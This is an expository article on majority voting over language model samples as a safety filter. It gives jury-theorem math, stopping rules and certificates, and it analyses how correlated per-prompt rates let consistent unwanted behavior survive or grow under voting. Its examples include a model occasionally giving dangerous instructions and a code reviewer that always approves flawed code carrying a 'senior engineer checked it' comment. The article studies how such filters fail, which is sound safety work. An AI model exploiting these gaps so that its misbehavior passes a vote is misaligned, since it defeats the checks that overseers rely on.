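# Majority voting over language model samples as a filter on rare dispositions

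## How a vote over samples works and what counts as a rare disposition

Majority voting over samples means giving a language model the same prompt several times and keeping the most common answer. Researchers introduced it in 2022 to make models more accurate on arithmetic and other problems with short answers, where a single attempt may contain a mistake that most attempts avoid. Models also sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, often in only some of their responses. For example, a model may refuse a request for dangerous instructions ninety-nine times and comply the hundredth. Voting might make models safer by filtering out these occasional lapses, as it can with occasional arithmetic mistakes.

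Whether a majority vote filters out a model's lapses depends on how those lapses are distributed. Understanding how they could be distributed requires knowing why a model gives different responses to the same prompt.

### Why the same prompt gets different responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the network takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program running the model then picks one token and adds it to the text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) represents the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token, so "cats are playful" is one path from the root. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along its path.

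The program can pick each token by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so in principle it yields the same response every time. Sampling draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Because each token becomes part of the context for all later ones, one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the response, and two responses with the same opening sentence can reach opposite conclusions. A "sample" here means one complete response generated by sampling.

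A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at temperature 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the unlikeliest tokens before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p.

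The measured rate of a rare behavior depends on these sampling settings as well as on the model. If an unwanted response has to begin with an unlikely token, changing the temperature can make that response several times more or less common, and truncation can make it impossible, without any change to the model.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that hosted language models do not always return identical text for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. A vote needs much more variation than that, so people who run one set the temperature well above zero.

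### Drawing, counting and returning an answer

The standard form of the vote comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Researchers already knew that models solve more problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before the answer. The usual practice was to produce one such chain by greedy decoding. Self-consistency replaces the single chain with many:

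1. Give the model the question, with a few worked examples that show the reasoning written out.
2. Draw N chains of reasoning, each independently of the others.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues used a small program that took the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Count how often each answer occurs and return the most frequent one.

If a₁, …, a_N are the extracted answers, the procedure returns the answer a that maximizes Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if aᵢ matches a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning behind each answer doesn't affect the count. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain of reasoning by the probability the model assigned to it. With a correction for length, the weighted count did about as well as the plain one, because the chains' probabilities were nearly equal.

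In one example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist named Henry stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even by different routes, while faulty chains agree less often.

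Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, can miss the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose that 40% of the model's reasoning paths on some question begin with the same words and end at a wrong answer, while the other 60% begin in several different ways and all end at the right one. Greedy decoding follows the most popular opening to the wrong answer, whereas a vote counts each answer's total over all openings. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning paths that lead to it.

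The modal answer to a prompt is the one with the highest total probability across all the paths that lead to it. There are far too many paths to add up, so the vote estimates the modal answer by sampling some paths and choosing the most common answer among them. With only a handful of samples, the most common answer may not be the modal one, especially when two answers have nearly equal probability.

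In the first experiments, PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, solved 56.5% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with one greedy chain and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples drawn at temperature 0.7. More recently, Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured a 3.9% error rate on held-out GSM8K problems for a vote over only five samples from gpt-4.1-mini, a small model.

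Wang and colleagues called their rule a majority vote, and the name is still used, but their formula describes a plurality vote. A majority vote returns an answer only if more than half of the samples give it, whereas a plurality vote returns the most frequent answer, whatever its share. When only two answers are possible, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, the two rules agree except in ties. When many answers are possible, they can differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that reaches the correct answer in only 30% of its samples. If the other 70% are spread over many different wrong answers, a plurality vote still returns the correct one, while a strict majority vote returns nothing.

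Such scatter is common on hard questions. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, drew up to 1,024 samples per problem from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and on a set of olympiad-style science problems they found about 250 distinct answers to each. They point out that the most probable answer may be far more probable than any other single answer and still less probable than all the others combined.

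They also distinguish whether an answer is the most common one from whether it is correct, since the two are easy to confuse. Counting samples shows only which answer the model gives most often, so any confidence that this answer is correct has to come from another source. The same caution applies when the question is about good conduct instead of arithmetic.

### Two ways for a behavior to be rare

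A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as refusing requests for dangerous information or agreeing with whatever opinion the user has just given. The term describes which responses the model gives and how often, not what happens inside it.

Measuring a disposition starts with a single prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled response to it shows a given behavior. A plainer name for this is the per-prompt rate. One of the paper's examples is a request for instructions for making chlorine gas. To estimate the per-prompt rate in this case, one can sample many responses to the request and calculate the fraction that contain usable instructions.

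Jones and colleagues found that many prompts produce a given behavior at small but nonzero rates, often below 1%. The model refused some prompts in most samples but occasionally gave useful instructions. A small test easily misses such behavior. At a true rate of 1%, a tester who draws 100 samples has a 37% chance of seeing no instance.

The average rate is the mean of the per-prompt rates over a set of prompts. If a model is reported to have done something unwanted in 10% of its responses, that figure is usually an average rate, which doesn't show how the rate varied from prompt to prompt.

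Suppose two assistants review computer code and answer yes or no to whether it is safe to release. The unwanted behavior is saying yes to code with a serious flaw. The first assistant is erratic and says yes in 10% of samples for any flawed program. The second is consistent. It says yes to a flawed program in every sample if the code carries a comment that a senior engineer has already checked it, and in no sample otherwise. One in ten flawed programs carries such a comment, so over a large set of flawed programs, both assistants say yes 10% of the time.

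| | Erratic assistant | Consistent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt rate | 10% on every program | 100% on a tenth of programs, 0% on the rest |
| Average rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one bad approval in ten randomly chosen programs, one sample each | 65% | 65% |
| Share of programs with a per-prompt rate above one half | 0% | 10% |
| Chance that a second sample for the same program repeats a bad approval | 10% | 100% |

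The third row is a version of what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behavior when each gets a single response. For prompts with rates p₁, …, pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Averaged over random choices of ten programs, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, for both assistants. So a tester who asks about each program once cannot tell the two assistants apart, however many programs the test includes, but can do so by asking about the same program again.

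The fourth row shows another of their measures, behavior frequency, which is the share of prompts whose per-prompt rate exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is the share of prompts on which the model shows the behavior more often than not. The two measures can move independently. A model with a behavior frequency of zero may still produce the behavior many times across millions of requests, because per-prompt rates below the threshold can still be above zero.

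Real models may fall between these extremes. A behavior that occurs 2% of the time on nine tenths of the prompts and 82% of the time on the remaining tenth also has an average rate of 10%. The average depends on which prompts the tester chooses. If none of them included a comment from a senior engineer, the consistent assistant would score 0%, and the tester would not learn what it does when one is present.

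On a yes-or-no question, a disposition's relation to the modal answer is simple because the behavior is one of the two answers. When more answers are possible, a behavior can take several forms, and the per-prompt rate adds them together. Suppose a model reporting a sales figure exaggerates it in 60% of samples, by a different amount each time, and gives the true figure in the other 40%. Exaggeration is the usual behavior on that prompt, but the modal answer is the true figure. Conversely, a particular false figure given in 30% of samples can be the modal answer if the honest responses split among several ways of rounding. The result of a vote therefore depends on which responses are treated as the same.

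A persona is a character, with its own traits and values, that a language model can enact. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn many personas from human writing, and that further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly meet. An unwanted response may therefore come from another persona that appears in a few samples, or from the Assistant reacting as it usually does to an uncommon prompt.

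A behavior can be rare because it is improbable on every prompt, or because it is routine only on prompts that seldom come up. The user of a vote sees only the winning answer. Which of these behaviors does voting remove from the winning answers, and which remain or become more frequent than in single samples?

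## When independent samples outvote a minority behavior

On a prompt with two possible answers, a majority vote suppresses a behavior that appears in fewer than half of the samples and amplifies one that appears in more than half. Both effects grow stronger with more samples, and both follow from the jury theorem Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet wanted to know how the reliability of a verdict depends on the number of jurors. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives, his theorem has three conditions:

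- The jury chooses between two options, one of which is correct.
- The jurors are independent, so learning that one voted correctly does not change the probability that another did.
- Every juror has the same probability p of voting correctly, and p is greater than one half.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the jury grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

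Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, prove the limit with the law of large numbers. In a large jury, the share of correct votes is almost certainly close to p, the probability that each juror votes correctly. If p is 0.6, the correct side has a majority whenever the share is within 0.1 of p, and the probability of this approaches 1 as the jury grows.

A different argument shows why the majority's accuracy rises steadily as the jury grows. Suppose two jurors join a jury of odd size. They can change the verdict only if the original margin was one vote and both vote for the losing side. Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong then occur in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is each juror's chance of being right. If p exceeds one half, more verdicts change for the better than for the worse.

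Both arguments hold whether or not the winning option is correct. Let p instead be the rate of an unwanted behavior on a given prompt, such as approving flawed code when the question is yes or no. As N grows, the behavior becomes more likely to win the vote if p is above one half, and less likely if p is below one half, because the other answer then has a probability above one half. If p is exactly one half, both answers are equally likely to win at any N.

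Human juries rarely meet the independence condition, because jurors hear the same witnesses and share the same misconceptions. Samples from a language model meet it more easily. With the prompt and settings fixed, the program draws each response from the same probability distribution without using the earlier ones, so the samples are independent and equally likely to give the wanted answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, rely on this property of ordinary sampling in their analysis of voting. The probability of the wanted answer is equal only across samples from one prompt, since it can vary between prompts. Sampling also does not ensure that this probability is above one half.

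### How much a few samples help

With an odd number N of samples, the behavior wins if at least (N + 1)/2 of them show it. The probability that exactly k samples show it is C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. The probability that the behavior wins is the sum of these terms over all the winning counts:

W(N, p) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

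With three samples, all three show the behavior with probability p³, and exactly two show it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three can be the exception. A majority therefore shows it with probability 3p² − 2p³. Subtracting the single-sample rate p leaves p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above.

If a behavior appears in a small fraction p of independent samples, the probability that it wins a three-sample majority vote is close to 3p². A model that complies with a dangerous request in 1% of samples and otherwise refuses would comply in about 0.03% of three-sample votes.

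The table gives the share of votes that the behavior wins.

| Per-prompt rate | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

If each independent sample has a 10% chance of showing the behavior, a majority vote over eleven samples makes it more than 300 times rarer. A service that handled a million such requests would still produce about 300 failures.

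The benefit shrinks quickly as the behavior's rate approaches one half. At 40%, the behavior still wins a quarter of eleven-sample votes, and it takes roughly 130 samples to bring that down to 1%. At 49%, it takes about 13,500. A vote over a handful of samples is therefore a good filter only when the behavior is clearly in the minority on a prompt.

If a behavior appears in 60% of samples on a prompt, an eleven-sample majority vote meant as a safeguard would raise that rate to about 75%, and a larger vote would raise it further.

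### Votes among many answers

In a plurality vote among many answers, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability as the number of samples N grows, so the vote converges to the most probable answer.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, study this limit. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was right in about 76% of single samples and 85% of five-sample votes. From a larger pool of samples, they estimated that unlimited voting would reach 90%. On the remaining tenth of the problems, the model's most common answer is wrong, so further samples cannot help.

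How common an answer must be to win depends on how the other answers divide the remaining probability. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) studied systems that run several independently written versions of a program and vote on the output. They assumed r possible outputs, with all the wrong ones equally likely, and showed that adding versions makes the system more reliable whenever each version is right with probability above 1/r. With four possible outputs, the threshold is 25% instead of 50%. They point out that equally likely errors are the best case. If one error is much more likely than the others, the system behaves as though it had fewer possible outputs, and the threshold rises.

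An example in *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a single sample from a model has a 30% chance of being right and a 10% chance of giving no usable answer. A plurality vote over 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time if the remaining 60% all goes to one wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if it is split evenly among 32 wrong answers.

This can help or hurt a filter on unwanted behavior, as in the earlier example of the exaggerated sales figure. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves that a single invalid answer can win even when most samples are valid, if the valid ones are split among enough different answers.

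A strict majority rule guards against such a win, because an answer with a probability below one half becomes less likely to gain a majority as N grows. Because the strict rule often returns nothing, McAllister and colleagues preferred to return the most frequent output and break ties at random, assuming that a wrong output is no worse than a missing one. That assumption is doubtful when the wrong output is a harmful action, and the strict rule may be the better choice in such cases.

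### How fast a plurality vote settles

The speed of convergence depends mainly on the two most common answers, the leader with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. A score that starts at zero tracks the difference between their vote counts. It rises by one when a sample gives the runner-up, falls by one when it gives the leader, and otherwise stays the same. The runner-up ties or beats the leader if the final score is zero or more.

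For any number t greater than 1, the quantity t^score is at least 1 in exactly those cases, and it is never negative. The probability of a tie or an upset is therefore no larger than the average value of t^score. Because the samples are independent, this average is

(p₂t + p₁/t + 1 − p₁ − p₂)^N.

It is smallest when t = √(p₁/p₂), which gives the bound

(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^N.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan bound the error by adding one such term for each rival. They also show that for large N the true error shrinks at the same exponential rate as the closest rival's term.

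If the leading answer has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.35, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.9937, and N has to reach about 730 before the bound falls to 1%. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation puts the number actually needed near 440. The first self-consistency experiments used 40 samples, and with that many this runner-up would tie or win about a quarter of the time. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.20, the bound would reach 1% at 28 samples. For two answers of similar probability, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of samples required.

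### Stopping rules

A fixed sample size uses more samples than needed on prompts where one answer dominates and too few on prompts where two answers are close in votes. A stopping rule checks the count after each new sample and ends the vote when the result seems clear.

Li and Li use a rule that requires no statistics: they stop sampling when the remaining samples can no longer change the winner. In a vote of 16, an answer with nine votes has already won. At this budget, the rule saved 28–30% of the samples and always returned the same answer as the full vote. However, a full vote of 16 can itself miss the answer the model gives most often, and the rule doesn't correct for that.

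Other rules estimate whether the current leader is the model's most common answer. Adaptive-Consistency (2023) uses only the counts of the top two answers. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains, it starts by treating every possible split between the two as equally likely, then updates on the counts to compute the probability that the leader is the more common answer. With a 95% threshold, sampling can stop after four unanimous samples (96.9%) but not after three (93.8%). If one of the first four samples disagrees, sampling can stop no earlier than a count of six to one.

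Komiyama and colleagues use a related rule that also allows for answers that have not appeared yet. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, gpt-oss-20b was as accurate with an average of three samples under this rule as with a fixed ten samples.

These rules take little compute, but they don't limit the error on any particular prompt. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the less common one takes all of the first four samples almost 6% of the time. Adaptive-Consistency with a 95% threshold would then stop and return the less common answer. In runs that continue past four samples, it can make the same mistake after any later sample.

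A rule with a guarantee has to account for this repeated checking, and Ota and colleagues do so with a betting argument. The user names a target answer before sampling begins. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each sample, bets a fraction λ of their current money that the target will appear rather than a rival. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ when the target appears and by 1 − λ when the rival appears, and otherwise stays the same. If the rival is at least as probable as the target, the bet is at best fair, so the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε, however many samples are drawn.

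For an error level of 5%, the gambler needs 20 units. With λ = 0.5, eight consecutive samples of the target are enough, and every appearance of the rival halves the money. The full procedure, CITE, combines several values of λ and adds a check for rivals that have not appeared yet. On a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified the modal answer of the open model Qwen3-30B in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average.

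The Martingale Majority Certificate of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan works on the same principle but does not require a target in advance. It bets on whichever answer is leading, first against the runner-up and then against all other answers combined. The second test is hard to pass when the samples are spread over many answers. On olympiad-style science problems with 1,024 samples, CITE's certification rate was about twice that of the Martingale Majority Certificate.

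When the leading answers are close in probability, any rule that only counts answers still needs many samples. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2021) proved that a rule comparing answers in pairs needs as few samples as possible as the error level ε approaches zero. For four answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this minimum grows as about 140 × ln(1/ε), or roughly 640 samples at an error level of 1%.

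A less efficient stopping rule can need too many samples even when every sample agrees. The rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) cannot stop before the 53rd sample at the 5% level, but the paper's experiments allowed only 20.

One way to reduce the number of samples needed is to get more information from each. At the end of a chain of reasoning, the model assigns a probability to every option on a multiple-choice question, but ordinary voting counts only the option drawn. Huang and colleagues used all the probabilities and needed 46–96% fewer chains on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Redux than rules that only count answers.

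Another option is to leave some votes undecided. *BARS* (2026) describes a rule that may return no answer when the sampling budget is too small to identify the most common one. A safety filter using such a rule could send undecided prompts to a human reviewer.

### What a certificate certifies

A certificate for the modal answer limits the probability of mistaking another answer for the model's most common one. Like any count of samples, it does not show that the answer is right or safe. Li and Long describe plurality voting as a "mode amplifier" because the bound on upsets, in which a less common answer wins the vote, also applies when the most common answer is wrong. The probability that the vote returns the right answer then falls exponentially with the number of samples.

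In an experiment that drew nine samples for each MATH-500 problem, a wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of the problems. Both models are small, and the experiment cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, so stronger models with more room to reason would probably do better. Measuring these rates for a given model requires problems with known answers.

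Voting over more samples also doesn't remove this kind of error. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems and measured its accuracy at 61.6% with ten samples and 62.2% with a hundred.

In the earlier code review example, a betting rule with λ = 0.5 and an error level of 5% will usually certify the erratic assistant's correct answer, "not safe", though an occasional stray approval delays the result. When a flawed program has a senior engineer's comment, the consistent assistant's samples all approve it, so the same rule certifies the wrong answer, "safe to release", after the minimum of eight samples.

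## What correlated errors do to the vote

When the consistent assistant approves the same flawed program eight times, none of the eight samples has influenced another, but anyone who has seen one bad approval can predict the rest. The samples share a prompt, which includes the senior engineer's comment, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to such a comment.

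Human juries have the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, secret ballots stop jurors from influencing each other's votes, but the votes still have common causes, such as a witness every juror heard. If one juror votes correctly, the evidence was probably good, so the other jurors were probably right too.

Whether samples from a language model count as independent depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows the prompt and its rate of unwanted responses, earlier samples give no information about later ones, and the formulas for independent votes apply exactly. If someone picks the prompt at random from a large set, an unwanted response suggests that the prompt tends to bring out the behavior, so a second unwanted response becomes more likely, by an amount that the error correlation measures.

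### A hidden rate for each prompt

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use a model from survey statistics to describe repeated sampling. They apply it to correct answers on mathematics problems, but it fits any property that a sample either has or lacks, including an unwanted behavior.

Each prompt has its own rate θ, which the tester doesn't see. Choosing a prompt at random fixes θ, and each sample for that prompt then shows the behavior with probability θ, independently of the others. The average of θ over the prompts is s.

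On a prompt with rate θ, two samples both show the behavior with probability θ². Over all prompts, this happens with probability E[θ²], the mean of θ². If the samples were independent across the whole set, the probability would be s². The difference, E[θ²] − s², is the variance of θ. Dividing it by s(1 − s), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)).

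The correlation is 0 if every prompt has the same rate, and 1 if every rate is either 0% or 100%. It can't be negative, because a variance can't be.

After one unwanted response, a second sample for the same prompt is unwanted with probability s + ρ(1 − s). For the two code-reviewing assistants, this probability is 10% for the erratic one (ρ = 0) and 100% for the consistent one (ρ = 1). A tester can therefore estimate ρ by drawing two samples for each of many prompts and counting how often both are unwanted.

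The model assumes very little, because Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite series of yes-or-no outcomes whose order carries no information behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden rate and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that bias.

On a prompt with rate θ, the behavior wins a vote of N samples with probability W(N, θ), the binomial sum from the previous section. The overall failure rate is the average of W(N, θ) over the prompts. As N grows, W(N, θ) approaches 0 where θ is below one half and 1 where it is above. *With many samples, the failure rate therefore approaches the share of prompts on which θ exceeds one half.* (Prompts at exactly one half add half their share, since the behavior wins the vote on them half the time.) *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, proves this limit for committees whose members share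 a cause of error. The limit is also the behavior frequency of Jones and colleagues with a threshold of one half.

A very large vote can raise a behavior's average rate s but cannot double it. Prompts with θ above one half each contribute more than one half to the average, so their share must be less than 2s. If a behavior has an average rate of 10%, unlimited voting might eliminate it or raise it to nearly 20%, depending on how the rate is spread across prompts.

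### Three ways to spread the same average

In each row of this table, a single sample shows the behavior 10% of the time.

| Per-prompt rates | ρ | Failure rate with five votes | With unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 0 | 0.86% | 0% |
| 100% on a tenth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 80% on an eighth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 0.78 | 11.8% | 12.5% |

The first row matches the earlier result for independent samples at a rate of 10%. When each prompt's rate is either 0% or 100%, all samples for a prompt agree, so the majority vote gives the same result as a single sample.

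In the last row, the mean of θ² is 0.8² / 8 = 0.08. Subtracting s² = 0.01 leaves a variance of 0.07, and dividing by 0.09 gives a correlation of 0.78. On the affected eighth of prompts, a fifth of the samples are still good, but the bad samples usually outvote them. The behavior wins 94.2% of five-sample votes on those prompts, or 11.8% of votes across all prompts. This is close to the maximum for a vote of five at an average rate of 10%, which is about 12.0%.

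The vote does more harm at a correlation of 0.78 than at 1. A higher correlation doesn't always make the vote worse, because the outcome depends on where the rates lie relative to one half.

A real set of prompts probably includes some on which the vote helps and some on which it hurts, and the balance can shift as the vote grows. Suppose that a behavior has a rate of 10% on four fifths of prompts and 55% on the rest, for an average of 19%. A vote of five lowers the average to 12.5%, but it rises to 12.7% with eleven samples and 16.9% with 101, and it approaches 20%, worse than a single sample, as more are added. The gains on the low-rate prompts come within a few samples, while the losses on prompts with rates just above one half build up slowly. A developer who tested only small votes would see an improvement and might wrongly expect larger votes to extend it. Bay and Yearick give the same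 explanation for other researchers' finding that voting accuracy rises and then falls with more samples on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

### Jury theorems with dependent voters

The closest parallel in the older literature is Dietrich and List (2004), *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, jurors all see the same body of evidence rather than the crime itself, and that evidence may mislead even an ideal reader. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. They also showed that if the standard of proof is high enough, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

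All the samples in a vote are drawn from the same prompt, much as all the jurors in a trial hear the same evidence. A misleading prompt can therefore lead most of the samples to the same wrong answer, so even agreement among a thousand samples doesn't rule out that the prompt is misleading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general tension between independence and competence. Jurors may be independent given all their common causes, but some combinations of causes will make them wrong more often than right. Averaged over all cases, jurors are plausibly right more often than wrong, but then their votes are correlated. The same is true of samples from a model. They are independent given the prompt, but the rate of unwanted behavior on that prompt may be above one half. The average rate over all prompts may be low, but the samples are then no longer independent. A low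 average rate is therefore not enough for Condorcet's theorem, which needs independence and competence at once.

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependence between the voters themselves. In one, jurors copy an opinion leader with some probability. This model fits committees better than separate samples, which are generated without access to each other. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that larger juries still do better as long as the average correlation between votes stays below a limit, which gets lower as the jury grows.

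Kaniovski (2008) showed in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that knowing the correlation between votes isn't enough to calculate how often the majority will be right. If three jurors are each right 75% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 84.4% of the time. If each pair of votes instead has a correlation of 0.2, the majority may be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three are right together. Kaniovski also found a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on how often the majority is right.

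The range is narrower for samples from a model, because their correlation has to come from a hidden rate of correct answers that varies by prompt. With the same 75% accuracy and 0.2 correlation, a three-sample vote is right between 78% and 84% of the time. Taking more samples doesn't remove the uncertainty. The distribution that gives 84% has a rate of 80% on fifteen sixteenths of prompts and 0% on the rest, so its vote can never be right more than about 94% of the time. The distribution that gives 78% has a rate of 60% on five eighths of prompts and 100% on the rest, so its vote's accuracy approaches 100% as samples are added.

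### The effective number of samples

Correlation does have an exact effect on a different task, which is estimating an average rate. Suppose a tester draws N samples for one randomly chosen prompt and uses the fraction that show the behavior as an estimate of s. If the samples were independent across the whole set, the variance of this estimate would be s(1 − s)/N. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, since each sample now tends to err in the same direction as the N − 1 others. The estimate is therefore as precise as one from

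N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent samples. This is the effective number of samples. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters. Members of one household tend to resemble each other, so interviewing five of them tells a pollster less about a country than interviewing five strangers.

As N grows, the effective number of samples approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, ten samples are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. The consistent assistant has a correlation of 1, so any number of its samples for one program is equivalent to a single sample.

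When a tester is measuring an average, sampling new prompts is more informative than drawing more samples from the same ones. If the tester chooses M prompts at random and draws N samples for each, the samples carry as much information as M × N_eff independent ones. Doubling the prompts therefore doubles the information, while doubling the samples per prompt may add almost nothing. Bay and Yearick recommend about 1/ρ samples per problem. In their example, with 256 samples per problem and a correlation of 0.5, a confidence interval that treats all the samples as independent is about eleven times too narrow.

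Such high correlations are not unusual when one model repeats a judgment. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item on the VerifyBench benchmark for 21 combinations of model and prompt wording. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation was not clearly related to a model's size or family.

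### Why the effective number does not predict a vote

Bay and Yearick insist that the effective number governs estimating an average, not choosing an answer. Any change in the share of samples that show a behavior moves the average, but it changes the outcome of a majority vote only when the share crosses one half.

Two sets of prompts can have the same average rate of 10% and the same correlation of one third but differ in how the behavior is distributed across prompts. In one set, the behavior has a rate of 40% on a quarter of the prompts and never appears on the others. In the other, it has a rate of 100% on one prompt in 28 and about 6.7% on the rest.

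| Failure rate | 40% on a quarter of prompts | 100% on one prompt in 28, 6.7% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10% | 10% |
| Five votes | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 101 votes | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Unlimited votes | 0% | 3.6% |

The effective number of independent votes is the same in both sets, 2.1 for five samples and at most 3 for any number. Yet a large vote eliminates the behavior in one set, while in the other the failure rate levels off at 3.6%. Three independent votes would fail 2.8% of the time in both. Which set does better depends on the size of the vote.

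Counting "effective votes" also goes wrong for a simpler reason. With independent votes at a rate of 10%, the failure rate never rises above 10%, however many votes are taken. The set with a rate of 80% on an eighth of prompts fails 11.8% of the time with five votes, up from 10% with one, and no effective number of votes can reproduce that increase.

Many papers nevertheless use the formula to explain what happens to a vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, show that under lasting positive correlation the variance of the vote share doesn't shrink to zero, and they infer that adding agents doesn't guarantee more reliable majorities. Their conclusion is right, because the error rate of some correlated groups does reach a floor, but the remaining variance doesn't cause that floor. If the disposition appears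 at a rate of 40% on a quarter of prompts, the variance doesn't vanish, yet the vote still becomes perfect. *Odds Law* correctly states that if the shared causes never push the committee's members below even odds of being right, correlation only slows the vote's improvement.

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) applies the formula to votes over eight attempts at olympiad-level mathematics problems and calculates that a correlation of 0.3 would leave 2.6 effective votes. To reduce the correlation, Nitarach gave some attempts different instructions, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 of 50 problems over 21 runs with the standard prompt, and 40, 40 and 38 with three mixtures of prompts, which is well within the variation between runs.

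Nitarach explains this by arguing that random sampling had already removed the correlation, and reports nineteen estimates of the correlation within single problems, all negative. These estimates are uninformative about the models, because the formula compares the attempts on a problem with the success rate of those same attempts. For N attempts, it always returns −1/(N − 1) whatever the mixture of right and wrong answers, which is −0.143 for eight attempts.

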